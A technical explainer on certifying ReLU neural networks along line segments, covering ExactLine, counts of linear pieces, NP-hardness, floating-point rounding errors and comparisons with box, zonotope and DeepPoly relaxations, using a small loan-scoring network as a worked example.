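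To see how layers compose, suppose a second layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and again replaces negative values with zero. On the middle piece, the score rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 halfway along, which adds a breakpoint at α = 1/2. The premium falls from 2 to 0 and passes 0.5 three quarters of the way along, which adds another at α = 7/12. Neither output passes 0.5 on the outer pieces, so they are not split. The two-layer network therefore has five linear pieces on this segment.

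The certificate covers only this person's expected path. A proof over the box with opposite corners Q and R would also have to cover a 20-year-old who earns $50,000.

### The bound on the number of pieces

Along a straight piece, each neuron of a ReLU layer changes sign at most once. A layer with d neurons therefore cuts each piece into at most d + 1 pieces, and l such layers produce at most (d + 1)^l. Sotoudeh and Thakur write this as O(d^l), meaning at most a constant times d^l for fixed l. The bound (d + 1)^l cannot be improved in general, because *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that with one input and at least three neurons in every layer, the maximum number of pieces is exactly the product of (neurons + 1) over the layers.

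Sotoudeh and Thakur cite an earlier algorithm by Xiang, Tran and Johnson for regions with the full dimension of the input space. For a network with l layers of d neurons, it has an upper bound of O((2^d)^l) pieces. It also needs at least on the order of l·2^d steps for any input region, because it considers every combination of signs in a layer. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 51^6, or about 18 billion, pieces for a segment and 2^300 for a full-dimensional region. The actual number of pieces for a segment is usually far lower than its bound.

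The effect of dimension is easiest to see with a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along one flat boundary, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on. With 1,000 neurons, the boundaries divide

- a line into at most 1,001 pieces,
- a plane into at most 500,501 regions,
- three-dimensional space into at most 166,667,501 regions.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this count to prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs takes time polynomial in the number of neurons. The time is exponential in the number of inputs, so the result is of little help for boxes around images. But a segment has only one dimension, no matter how many coordinates its points have.

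In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) apply the idea of separate linear pieces to full-dimensional boxes. For each neuron in turn, their program uses a solver to check whether the neuron can be on somewhere in the current region, and whether it can be off. If both are possible, the program splits the region. The number of regions can be exponential in the number of neurons, and each check requires solving a system of linear inequalities. On a segment, the same check requires only a division. For both boxes and segments, the user can list the pieces once and then test any number of properties against that list.

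### Is the method polynomial?

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe their analysis as polynomial in the worst case "for a fixed number of layers". The condition is essential because the exponent l in d^l is the number of layers.

A tent function shows what happens when depth grows. On inputs from 0 to 1, let

T(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − 0.5, 0).

This function uses two neurons. It rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. When we apply T to its own output, the outer function bends where the inner one passes 0.5, at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, so T(T(x)) has four pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces and adds two neurons, so T composed k times has 2^k pieces and uses 2k neurons. With k = 30, a network of 60 neurons has more than a billion pieces between 0 and 1. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives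 a similar example with four neurons per layer.

This example leaves open the possibility of a faster method that avoids listing the pieces. But *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. The proof reduces verification of networks with n true-or-false inputs to verification of a network with a single real input. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can verify every network along a segment in time polynomial in the network's size.

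Depth is enough to make verification hard even when every layer is narrow. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), a ReLU network with one neuron per layer is monotone, has polynomially many pieces, and can be verified in polynomial time. But *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that for feedforward networks of width four, deciding whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set is NP-complete.

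"Polynomial" is therefore accurate for networks of fixed depth, say six layers, and growing width, but misleading for networks that grow deeper. Modern image classifiers often have dozens of layers.

### How many pieces real networks have

Networks that approach the exponential bound are unusual. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies networks with random weights and biases, as they are just before training. It proves that the average number of pieces along a segment is roughly proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the segment. This average depends little on how the neurons are divided into layers.

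The exponential bound assumes that every neuron cuts every existing piece. In a random network, the value entering a neuron usually crosses zero only a few times along the segment, and each crossing adds one breakpoint. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of pieces, whereas in the worst case each layer multiplies the number of pieces.

The theorem assumes that the biases are spread out and that the values inside the network change at a moderate rate. Training could break these assumptions, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted pieces during training. They used fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In each of six training runs, they counted the pieces along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image. Before training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early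 in training, rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of the number of neurons over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) repeated the count over 100 epochs, on networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and reported similar results.

Hanin and Rolnick also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, which produces 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. Most of the linear pieces disappeared, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network. Someone can still build one deliberately, but ExactLine would then run out of time or memory rather than return a false certificate.

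These MNIST networks are small. Sotoudeh and Thakur give counts for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, along segments from a black image to a test image:

| Network | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|
| convsmall | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 3,579 |
| convbig | 14,065 |

The averages seem to exclude some images that needed too many samples in another part of the experiment, so they may not be typical of the whole test set. They are still far below any exponential bound because, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, most neurons stay on or stay off along the whole segment. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

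A segment with 14,065 pieces has 14,066 endpoints, well below the 65,281 runs that trying every 8-bit image on a segment can take.

In 2019, the program took more than an hour on much larger networks, classifiers for ImageNet (a collection of full-sized photographs), mainly because of their very large max-pooling layers. Storing the internal values for thousands of endpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program had to divide the segment and process the parts separately. Image generators can have so many pieces that researchers replace some of them with boxes.

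### Adversarial directions and robust training

Because ExactLine counts pieces exactly, Sotoudeh and Thakur could use it to test a well-known explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed that these examples exist because networks are too linear. In their view, the network is close to a single affine function around an ordinary image, and thousands of tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the output. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

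Sotoudeh and Thakur found many breakpoints on the segment between an image and its adversarial version, so the two do not lie on the same linear piece. They also compared the number of linear pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction and in a random direction. The median ratio of FGSM to random was 1.78 on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 1.36 on MNIST. For about a quarter of the MNIST images, the FGSM direction had no more pieces per unit of distance than the random one.

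A function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear, since neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces between it and the adversarial image, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is stronger evidence against the linear explanation than the piece counts, because the explanation requires only that the network be approximately linear.

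They then counted pieces for networks trained to resist attacks, using two training methods. DiffAI computes bounds over a region around each training image and trains the network to keep the label throughout the region. PGD training uses adversarial examples found by repeated gradient steps. The table gives the median number of pieces in an ordinary network divided by the median in a robustly trained one, so a value above 1 means the robustly trained network had the lower median.

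| Comparison | Direction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary / DiffAI | FGSM | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary / DiffAI | random | 2.50 | 3.43 |
| Ordinary / PGD | FGSM | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary / PGD | random | 0.80 | 1.51 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. The figures support this for DiffAI on both datasets, but for PGD only on CIFAR-10, since the PGD-trained MNIST networks typically had more pieces than the ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces helps make a network robust, robust training happens to reduce the number of pieces, or something else causes both. Whatever the reason, a DiffAI network takes less computation to verify along a segment because it has fewer endpoints to check.

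The same list of pieces gives exact values for integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by averaging the network's gradient along the segment from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Implementations normally estimate this average from sampled points. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each piece that ExactLine finds, so one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length, gives the exact result. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual estimates were off by 24% to 45% on average. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end samples half weight, needed fewer samples for the same accuracy.

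### Networks without linear pieces

ExactLine requires piecewise affine layers. Smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid have no linear pieces, so the margin along a segment has no straight parts. Attention, the central operation in language models, has no linear pieces either, because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input and usually passes them through an exponential function.

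A proof is still possible if we know how sharply the margin can curve. Suppose the second derivative of each score difference along the segment is at most β in absolute value. Between two points a distance h apart, each difference can fall below the straight line between its end values by at most βh²/8. If the margins at both ends exceed this amount, the margin is positive everywhere between them. For β = 8 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 8 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a slope limit of L = 4 at the same spacing. Placing the points ten times closer together lowers the curvature threshold a hundredfold but the slope threshold only tenfold. As with L, it is hard to prove a bound β that is low enough to be useful.

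Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to measure how hard a ball is to verify. Their measure is the number of affine functions needed to approximate the margin within a given tolerance. For smooth networks, their bound on this number is (1 + c)^n, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of dimensions and c grows with the square root of the curvature. The bound is manageable for n = 1 even when the function is sharply curved, but for n = 3,072 it is extremely large unless c is close to zero.

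Exact verification doesn't require linear pieces when a network uses squaring as its activation function, because each score is then a polynomial in α along the segment. Sturm's theorem gives the number of roots of a polynomial in an interval, so it can be used to decide whether any score difference reaches zero. However, the polynomial's degree doubles with each layer, so depth again makes the computation difficult.

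General verifiers have begun to support such networks. Troxell and colleagues tested five of them on ball problems constructed so that the correct answer was always "robust". α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved all 17 problems with softmax attention, while Marabou and nnenum did not support the networks. Of the 22 problems with polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved 16 and NeuralSAT 11. Attention has no linear pieces to enumerate, so the successful tools have to bound its values. A tool that can do this for a ball could in principle do it for a segment. However, the attention problems were built around simple arguments for robustness, so success on them is weak evidence that the tools would work on a trained language model.

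### Rounded breakpoints

The proof that checking the ends of the pieces is enough assumes that the breakpoints are exact. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute them in floating-point arithmetic, so each may be slightly off. They consider the errors small and unlikely to matter in practice, but even a small error can make a certificate false.

Suppose the margin near a breakpoint at α = 1/3 is 100·|α − 1/3| − 0.000001, which is negative at the breakpoint. If rounding shifts the computed breakpoint by 0.0000001, the margin at the shifted point is 0.00001 − 0.000001 = 0.000009. The program computes a positive value and certifies a segment that contains an error.

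One way to repair this is to place one point slightly before each computed breakpoint and another slightly after it. This leaves two kinds of interval to check.

- **The long intervals between breakpoints.** If every neuron has the same on/off state at both ends of an interval, the network is affine on it. In the first layer, each neuron's input is affine, so with the same sign at both ends it has that sign throughout. The layer's output is then affine as well, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The program doesn't have to trust the computed breakpoints at all.
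- **The tiny intervals around breakpoints.** Here a limit L on the slope of the margin is enough, even a very poor one. Take L = 3.5 billion, the limit for twenty layers that can each triple a distance. On an interval of length 10⁻¹², the margins at the ends have to exceed only 3.5 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² / 2 = 0.00175.

The program still has to compute the signs and margins reliably, for example by tracking the largest possible rounding error or by using exact fractions. Fractions work because the stored weights are fractions and each breakpoint solves a linear equation with fractional coefficients, but they can become very long. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) describes exact fractions as too slow at scale for a different calculation, finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance.

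Other exact verifiers have numerical problems too. Troxell and colleagues calculated the largest ball on which certain small networks keep their label, then tested verifiers on balls with 99.9% of that radius. Several wrongly reported a counterexample. On balls slightly larger than the limit, a bug made one popular verifier certify networks that were not robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug. ExactLine reports the lowest margin as well as a yes or no, so a user can see whether a segment is a close case.

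### The network that actually runs

Even with perfect breakpoints, the certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed network. In one network that Szász and colleagues used, planted behaviour made accuracy on test digits fall from 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that calculates without rounding would not catch this, because the deployed network rounds.

Murray examined how much rounding matters in networks without planted behaviour. The certifier in these experiments works with exact fractions and certifies a ball when the margin at its centre exceeds the distance times a slope limit. To find false certificates, Murray started at a test image, used an attack to cross into another class, and repeatedly halved the segment back towards the original image. For all three networks tested, this search found pairs of inputs next to the boundary that the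 32-bit network labelled differently, although the certifier had proved that the label could not change. The distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in ordinary use. At the usual distance of 0.3 for MNIST, a search over 8-bit images near the certified test images found no false certificate.

Murray then changed the MNIST network by adding a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times as large. Accuracy hardly changed (98.33% compared with 98.40%), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. The certificate was false for at least 24 of them. The same test found at least 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and at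 least 370 for one on CIFAR-10.

Murray accounts for rounding by calculating how far it can move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball and requiring that much extra margin. The same idea could make a segment certificate valid for the deployed network. A segment of length s lies inside the ball of radius s/2 around its midpoint. If rounding moves each score by at most e in that ball, and the lowest margin that ExactLine finds is above 2e, then the 32-bit network is also correct at every point of the segment that it can receive as input. Rounding also puts inputs that a program computes along the segment slightly off it, so they need a little more margin.

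This would cover only some of the networks that ExactLine can handle. Murray's theory applies to fully connected layers with activation functions that a computer evaluates without rounding, which includes ReLU but not tanh or sigmoid. It also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation to the nearest representable number. The extra margin eliminated few certificates on most of the networks Murray tested. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the particular network in 64-bit arithmetic restored most of them.

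## How boxes and other convex regions compare with segments

Most verification tools accept a box of inputs and have no special support for segments. A user can still certify a segment with such a tool by enclosing it in a box, because a proof over the box also covers the segment. But the box may contain inputs on which the property is false, and then the proof fails even if the property holds on the whole segment. Other convex sets fit the segment more closely, and they can include small deviations from it, such as camera noise.

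### The loan segment in a box

The segment for the loan network runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. Its bounding box, the smallest box that contains it, includes every combination of an age from 20 to 30 and an income from $30,000 to $50,000. Before the ReLU, the network's first neuron computes −1.7·age + income + 3, with income in thousands of dollars.

- Over the box, the lowest value is −1.7·30 + 30 + 3 = −18, and the highest is −1.7·20 + 50 + 3 = 19.
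- On the segment, the value only rises from −1 to 2.

For the second neuron, the range is −22 to 24 over the box and −2 to 4 on the segment.

The difference arises because age and income rise together on the segment but vary independently in the box. Adding ten years of age lowers the first neuron's value by 17, and adding $20,000 of income raises it by 20. On the segment both changes happen at once and mostly cancel, which leaves a range of width 20 − 17 = 3. In the box they can happen separately, so the width is 20 + 17 = 37.

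A neuron with weights wᵢ has a range of width |Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Qᵢ)| on the segment and Σ |wᵢ|·|Rᵢ − Qᵢ| over the box. With 3,072 terms of equal size and random signs, the width over the box is typically about √3072, or 55, times the width on the segment. Real weights and images are not random, so this is only a rough guide to how much precision a box can lose in the first layer alone.

Two corners of the box produce the values −18 and 19, so more careful arithmetic would not shrink this range. Suppose we want to prove that the score exceeds the premium on the last third of the segment, where the difference is at least 1. The bounding box of that third includes a 30-year-old who earns about $43,300. This person gets a score of 0 and a premium of about 6.7, so the property is false on the box and no sound verifier can certify it there.

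### A chain of shorter boxes

We can reduce the loss by cutting the segment into k equal parts and enclosing each part in its own box. Each box is k times narrower in every coordinate, so the first neuron's range within it has width 37/k. Together the boxes give a range from −1 − 17/k to 2 + 17/k. For k = 10 this is −2.7 to 3.7, and for k = 100 it is −1.17 to 2.17.

With enough boxes, interval bound propagation can prove the property on the last third. The hardest box to verify starts at α = 2/3, where the score is 1 and the premium is 0. If this box covers a share δ of the whole segment, the score can fall by up to 17δ within it and the premium can rise by up to 20δ. The score minus the premium is therefore at least 1 − 37δ, which is positive if δ is below 1/37. For the last third, thirteen is the smallest number of equal boxes that works. ExactLine only has to run the network at the two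 ends of that third.

The number of boxes also depends on the margin. If the score exceeds the premium by only 0.01 at the start of a box, the box can cover at most 0.01/37, or about 0.03%, of the segment. Deeper networks usually need even shorter boxes, because interval bounds lose precision at every layer.

Even so, covering a segment takes far fewer boxes than dividing a full-dimensional box equally finely. Cutting each of d coordinates into k parts produces k^d smaller boxes. For the loan network with k = 10, that is 100 boxes, and only the 10 on the diagonal contain a stretch of the segment. With 3,072 coordinates, just halving each one produces 2^3072 boxes, or about 10^925. Branch-and-bound tools avoid most of these splits in practice, but not in the worst case.

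### Zonotopes and linear bounds

We can give a segment to a tool that accepts only boxes by adding an affine layer in front of the network that turns a number α into the input Q + α(R − Q). The new network's only input is α, which ranges over the interval from 0 to 1, and an interval is a one-dimensional box. The added layer can be merged with the affine layer that follows it. In the loan network, the merged layer gives 3α − 1 for the first neuron and 4 − 6α for the second, and the ranges of these expressions are exactly the neurons' ranges on the segment. If interval bound propagation processes the two layers separately instead, it computes the segment's bounding box after the first layer and loses the tighter bounds.

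A zonotope preserves the link between coordinates without any merging. It is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The loan segment is a zonotope with centre (25, 40) and one generator, (5, 10). Its bounding box has the same centre but two generators, (5, 0) and (0, 10), whose multipliers vary independently. An affine layer maps the centre and the generators to new ones. For the segment, this gives 0.5 + 1.5e and 1 − 3e, where e is the shared multiplier, so one value still rises as the other falls.

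Linear-bound methods instead bound each neuron above and below by affine functions of earlier values. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, DeepPoly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes another, CROWN, as mathematically identical to DeepPoly.

Zonotopes and linear bounds both represent the starting segment exactly and lose no precision at affine layers. They also lose none at a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign across the set, because the ReLU is affine there. They lose precision only at a ReLU whose input x can be both negative and positive, where they replace the bent graph of max(x, 0) with a convex region that contains it.

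On the loan segment, the first neuron's input runs from −1 to 2. The table compares several ways to enclose y = max(x, 0) on that range. The last column gives the part of the segment where each method proves, in one pass over the whole segment, that the score exceeds the premium.

| Method | Bounds on y | Area enclosed | Proven for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | 6 | no α |
| Zonotope | 2x/3 ≤ y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 | 2 | α > 7/9 |
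| DeepPoly | x ≤ y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 | 1.5 | α > 5/7 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0 ≤ y and x ≤ y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 | 1 | α > 5/7 |
| ExactLine | y = max(x, 0) | 0 | α > 5/9 |

DeepPoly gives a score of at least 3α − 1 and, with the same kind of upper bound for the second neuron, a premium of at most 4 − 4α. The difference is therefore at least 7α − 5, which is positive for α above 5/7. Intervals give a difference between −4 and 2. This happens to be the exact range, because the score is lowest where the premium is highest, but it doesn't show where on the segment the difference becomes positive.

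Cutting the segment helps here too. On the half with α above 1/2, the first neuron's input is always positive, so only the second neuron needs an approximation. DeepPoly's lower bound becomes 5α − 3, which proves the property for α above 3/5. If we cut at the breakpoints 1/3 and 2/3, no neuron's input changes sign inside a part, so both zonotopes and linear bounds are exact.

In deeper networks, DeepPoly bounds a neuron by repeatedly replacing earlier values with their linear bounds until only the inputs remain. Terms can then cancel before the method substitutes the input ranges. Singh and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, in which one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a difference of at least −1, which leaves open which score is larger. Substituting back to the inputs gives a difference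 of at least 1, so the first score is always larger.

The same substitution explains why DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower bounds. If a value depends on p earlier neurons with positive weights and each has two lower bounds, substitution can produce up to 2^p combinations. DeepPoly uses only the bound that encloses the smaller area, so its running time stays polynomial in the size of the network.

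### Why curved paths are harder for convex methods

All the enclosures in the table except ExactLine's are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. A verifier that encloses a whole path in one convex region and certifies that region therefore also certifies every point on the lines between points of the path. These lines add no inputs if the path is a segment, but if it is a curve, they include points off the path, where the property may be false.

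Rotating a handwritten 3 by 180 degrees makes it look like a mirrored 3, and the average of the original and rotated images looks like a faint 8. This average is not on the path of rotated images, but every convex region that contains the path also contains the average. If the network correctly labels the average as an 8, no verifier can certify the label "3" for the whole region, even if the network is right at every angle where a person would still read a 3.

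The same problem arises for paths that a generative model produces. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) illustrates it with images of a head turning from one side to the other. Any convex region that contains the first and last images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a meaningless double exposure.

The usual remedy is to cut the path into short parts and enclose each separately. If the path is smooth, cutting it into k parts shrinks the largest gap between the path and its chords by a factor of about k². At a kink, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

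A ReLU layer turns a straight segment into a bent path, so convex methods can run into the same difficulty inside the network. In the loan network, the pair (score, premium) moves from (0, 4) to (0, 2), then to (1, 0), then to (2, 0). Suppose a further layer computes the lower of the two outputs. Along the path, this value is at most 2/3, which it reaches at α = 5/9. But the straight line from (0, 4) to (2, 0) passes through (4/3, 4/3), where the lower output is 4/3. Any convex region that encloses the path also contains this point, so a method that uses only that region cannot prove that the lower output stays below 1.

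Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove the general result for any method whose linear constraints each involve only neighbouring layers. If the network is split at any layer into an early and a late part, the method's bounds are no better than the exact bounds of the late part over the convex hull of the early part's outputs (the smallest convex set that contains them). In the example, even the most precise method of this kind therefore gives an upper bound of at least 4/3.

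### How much can better relaxations prove?

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that, for intervals, choosing or training a network to suit the method cannot avoid these losses, even for three points on a line. The network's output should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Each label should also hold at all inputs closer to its point than to the other two, and interval bound propagation should be able to prove this for every shorter interval around the point.

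A network with the right outputs is easy to build. One example is

1 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0),

which equals 1 − |x| and is positive exactly between −1 and 1. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, the true minimum is 0.4. But interval bound propagation allows both neurons to be 0.6 at once and returns 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Mirman and colleagues prove that every ReLU network with the right outputs has such a failure. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two different inputs, there is an interval strictly between them for which the bounds from interval bound propagation include that output. A network with the right outputs must be zero at both −1 and 1 because it is continuous. The bounds therefore include zero for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, so the method cannot prove that the network is positive there.

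This limit may apply only to intervals that come very close to −1 and 1, where the margin is tiny. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as tight as one likes. The problem is more serious for networks with one hidden layer. If the labels alternate at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, and there are nine or more points, interval bound propagation cannot prove all the labels within a distance of 0.5 for any such network. Both limits apply to a single pass over each interval, so a user can still cut the intervals into shorter ones.

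Baader and colleagues ask the same question about more precise methods. They call an analysis precise if its lower and upper bounds are exact on every box of inputs. The table shows, for piecewise linear functions with one input, whether some ReLU network both computes the function and has a precise analysis.

| Method | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
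| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | yes | yes | yes |

The margin of a ReLU network along a segment is a piecewise linear function of one input, so these results apply directly to segments. But "yes" means only that some network computes the function with tight bounds. A trained network may compute the same function with different neurons and have loose bounds. A margin that falls, rises and falls again is neither monotone nor convex, so it can fall under the case that is still open for DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation.

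With two inputs, no ReLU network for max(x, y) has a precise analysis under the triangle relaxation or any other method that treats neurons one at a time, even though the function is convex and never decreases as an input grows. For example, the obvious network computes y + max(x − y, 0). If x and y vary independently between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives the upper bound y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

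The same bound is exact on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where x = α and y = 1 − α. The bound becomes (1 − α) + α = 1 at every point on the segment. The relaxation and the network are unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from restricting the inputs to one dimension.

Multi-neuron relaxations recover some of the lost precision by enclosing several neurons of a layer together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, give an example with inputs a and b between −1 and 1 and the output

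max(a + b, 0) + 2·max(a − b, 0).

The output is never more than 4. Treating the two neurons separately gives an upper bound of 5, because it allows a + b and a − b to both be near 2, which is impossible. Treating them together gives exactly 4. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, enclosing the neurons in groups of three instead of one at a time reduced the volume of the output box from about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁵. The classifier has ten outputs, so the range of each became about eight times narrower on average.

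Even so, Mao and colleagues show that no fixed convex relaxation of this kind is complete. For any convex set of inputs, including a segment, and any size of error, there is a ReLU network for which the bound is off by at least that much. This holds even if the method can enclose, say, 99% of the network's layers at once. The proof inserts layers that pass their inputs along unchanged, until the early and late parts of the network are too far apart for the method to relate them directly.

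Partitioning the inputs avoids this problem. Mao and colleagues prove that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds if we cut the input set into finitely many convex parts and each part stays convex as it passes through the layers. The linear pieces that ExactLine finds meet this condition, because every layer maps a piece to a straight segment or a single point.

Exact bounds can take much more work with methods that treat neurons one at a time. Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with DeepPoly needs, in the worst case, as many parts as the network has on/off patterns on the input set. With intervals, no finite number of parts gives the exact maximum of y + max(x − y, 0) on the square from 0 to 1, which is 1. The part that contains the corner (1, 1) always has some width, and intervals add that width to the maximum. Smaller parts shrink this excess toward zero,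 so intervals can prove any bound strictly above 1 with finitely many parts.

A better relaxation reduces the number of parts. Restricting the inputs to a segment also reduces it, often by much more, because few of a network's on/off patterns occur along a line.

### What a box certificate covers

A box certificate is harder to obtain than a segment certificate because it covers every segment and curve inside the box. For example, a certificate that allows each pixel value in a photograph to change by up to 8/255 covers all brightness changes of up to eight steps. It also covers uniform haze of any colour up to a level of 8/255, or about 3%, since haze at level t changes each pixel value by at most t. It covers unanticipated changes too, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

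A segment certificate proves nothing about inputs just off the segment unless we also have a proven limit on how fast the margin changes with the input. Without that limit, the margin may be large everywhere on the segment even though a tiny change to a few pixels would cause an error at every point on it.

Ball certificates can also replace a segment certificate if the balls together cover the segment. Suppose the pixel that changes most between Q and R goes from 0 to 1, so the segment has length 1 in the largest-coordinate distance. A ball of radius 8/255 centred on the segment covers a stretch of length 16/255. Since 255/16 is about 15.9, 16 evenly spaced balls cover the segment. With a radius of 2/255, covering it takes 64 balls.

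Certifying these balls proves more than certifying the segment, but the protection around the segment is uneven. Halfway between two centres, the segment is almost at the edge of both balls, so an input slightly to the side may lie outside them. Balls of radius r cover every input within a distance t of the segment only if their centres are at most 2(r − t) apart. For r = 8/255 and t = 4/255, this coverage takes 32 balls instead of 16.

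Whether this is practical depends on the network. Every ball has to pass, and a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per ball may need almost four and a half hours for 16 balls, whereas ExactLine often takes seconds. If the segment passes close to another class without entering it, some balls will contain real errors, so no verifier can certify them. A user could combine the two methods by keeping the balls that pass and running ExactLine on the stretches between them, but those stretches would have no protection against noise.

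If the aim is only to cover the segment, bounding boxes of its parts are better than balls. In a ball, every pixel can vary by the full radius, but in a bounding box, each pixel can vary only as much as it does along that part of the segment.

### Segments with noise around them

To allow for a little noise in each pixel, a certificate has to cover all inputs

Q + α(R − Q) + η,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and every coordinate of η lies between −t and t. Together they form a thin tube around the segment.

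For any positive t, the tube has thickness in every direction, so exact verification is NP-hard, as it is for boxes, and the exact method loses its advantage. ExactLine can still find errors in the tube by checking segments that run through it. Sotoudeh and Thakur propose a similar use as future work, in which a verification tool first looks for counterexamples along lines and starts its slower complete search only if it finds none.

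Convex methods need no such change. The tube is a zonotope with one long generator for the segment and one short generator per coordinate for the noise, so 3,073 generators are enough for a small colour photograph. For a linear-bound method, we can again put an affine layer in front of the network, this time with α and the coordinates of η as inputs. These inputs vary independently, so their possible values form a box, which any ordinary verifier accepts.

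Suppose the age in the loan network can be off by up to half a year and the income by up to $500, so that t = 0.5. The first neuron ranges from −1 to 2 on the segment. The noise widens this range by 1.7·0.5 + 0.5 = 1.35 on each side, giving −2.35 to 3.35 on the tube. Adding the same noise to the bounding box gives −19.35 to 20.35, so the tube keeps almost all of the benefit of knowing that age and income rise together.

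We can also calculate how much noise would break the property on the last third of the segment. The worst case is again at α = 2/3, with the age too high by t and the income too low by t. The score is then 1 − 2.7t and the premium is 3.3t, so the difference is 1 − 6t. The property holds for all t below 1/6, which corresponds to about two months of age and $167 of income. For t = 0.1, DeepPoly computes the exact minimum difference of 0.4 in one pass.

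This is easy with two neurons. In a large network, many neurons change sign along a long segment, so the linear bounds for the whole tube may be too loose to prove anything. Cutting the range of α into k parts gives k shorter tubes, with fewer neurons changing sign in each. Each tube is about as hard to certify as a ball with the same noise, and the total computation can be similar to that for a row of balls. But the number of parts grows with the length of the segment, not with the number of coordinates.

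In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues used this strategy for a thickened curve. They allowed a small change to every pixel of an image, then considered all rotations of the resulting images up to a given angle. Enclosing this whole set at once was too imprecise to prove that the label stays the same, so they divided the range of angles into smaller ranges and proved the property for each with DeepPoly. Together, these proofs certify the label for the full range of angles and all the allowed pixel changes.

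## Mixing segments with boxes to verify larger networks

ExactLine stores the network's internal values at every breakpoint, and an image generator can produce too many breakpoints to store. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, a verifier that follows some pieces exactly and encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes. The 2020 preprint calls the method ApproxLine. The numbers given here come from the preprint and may differ from those in the published paper.

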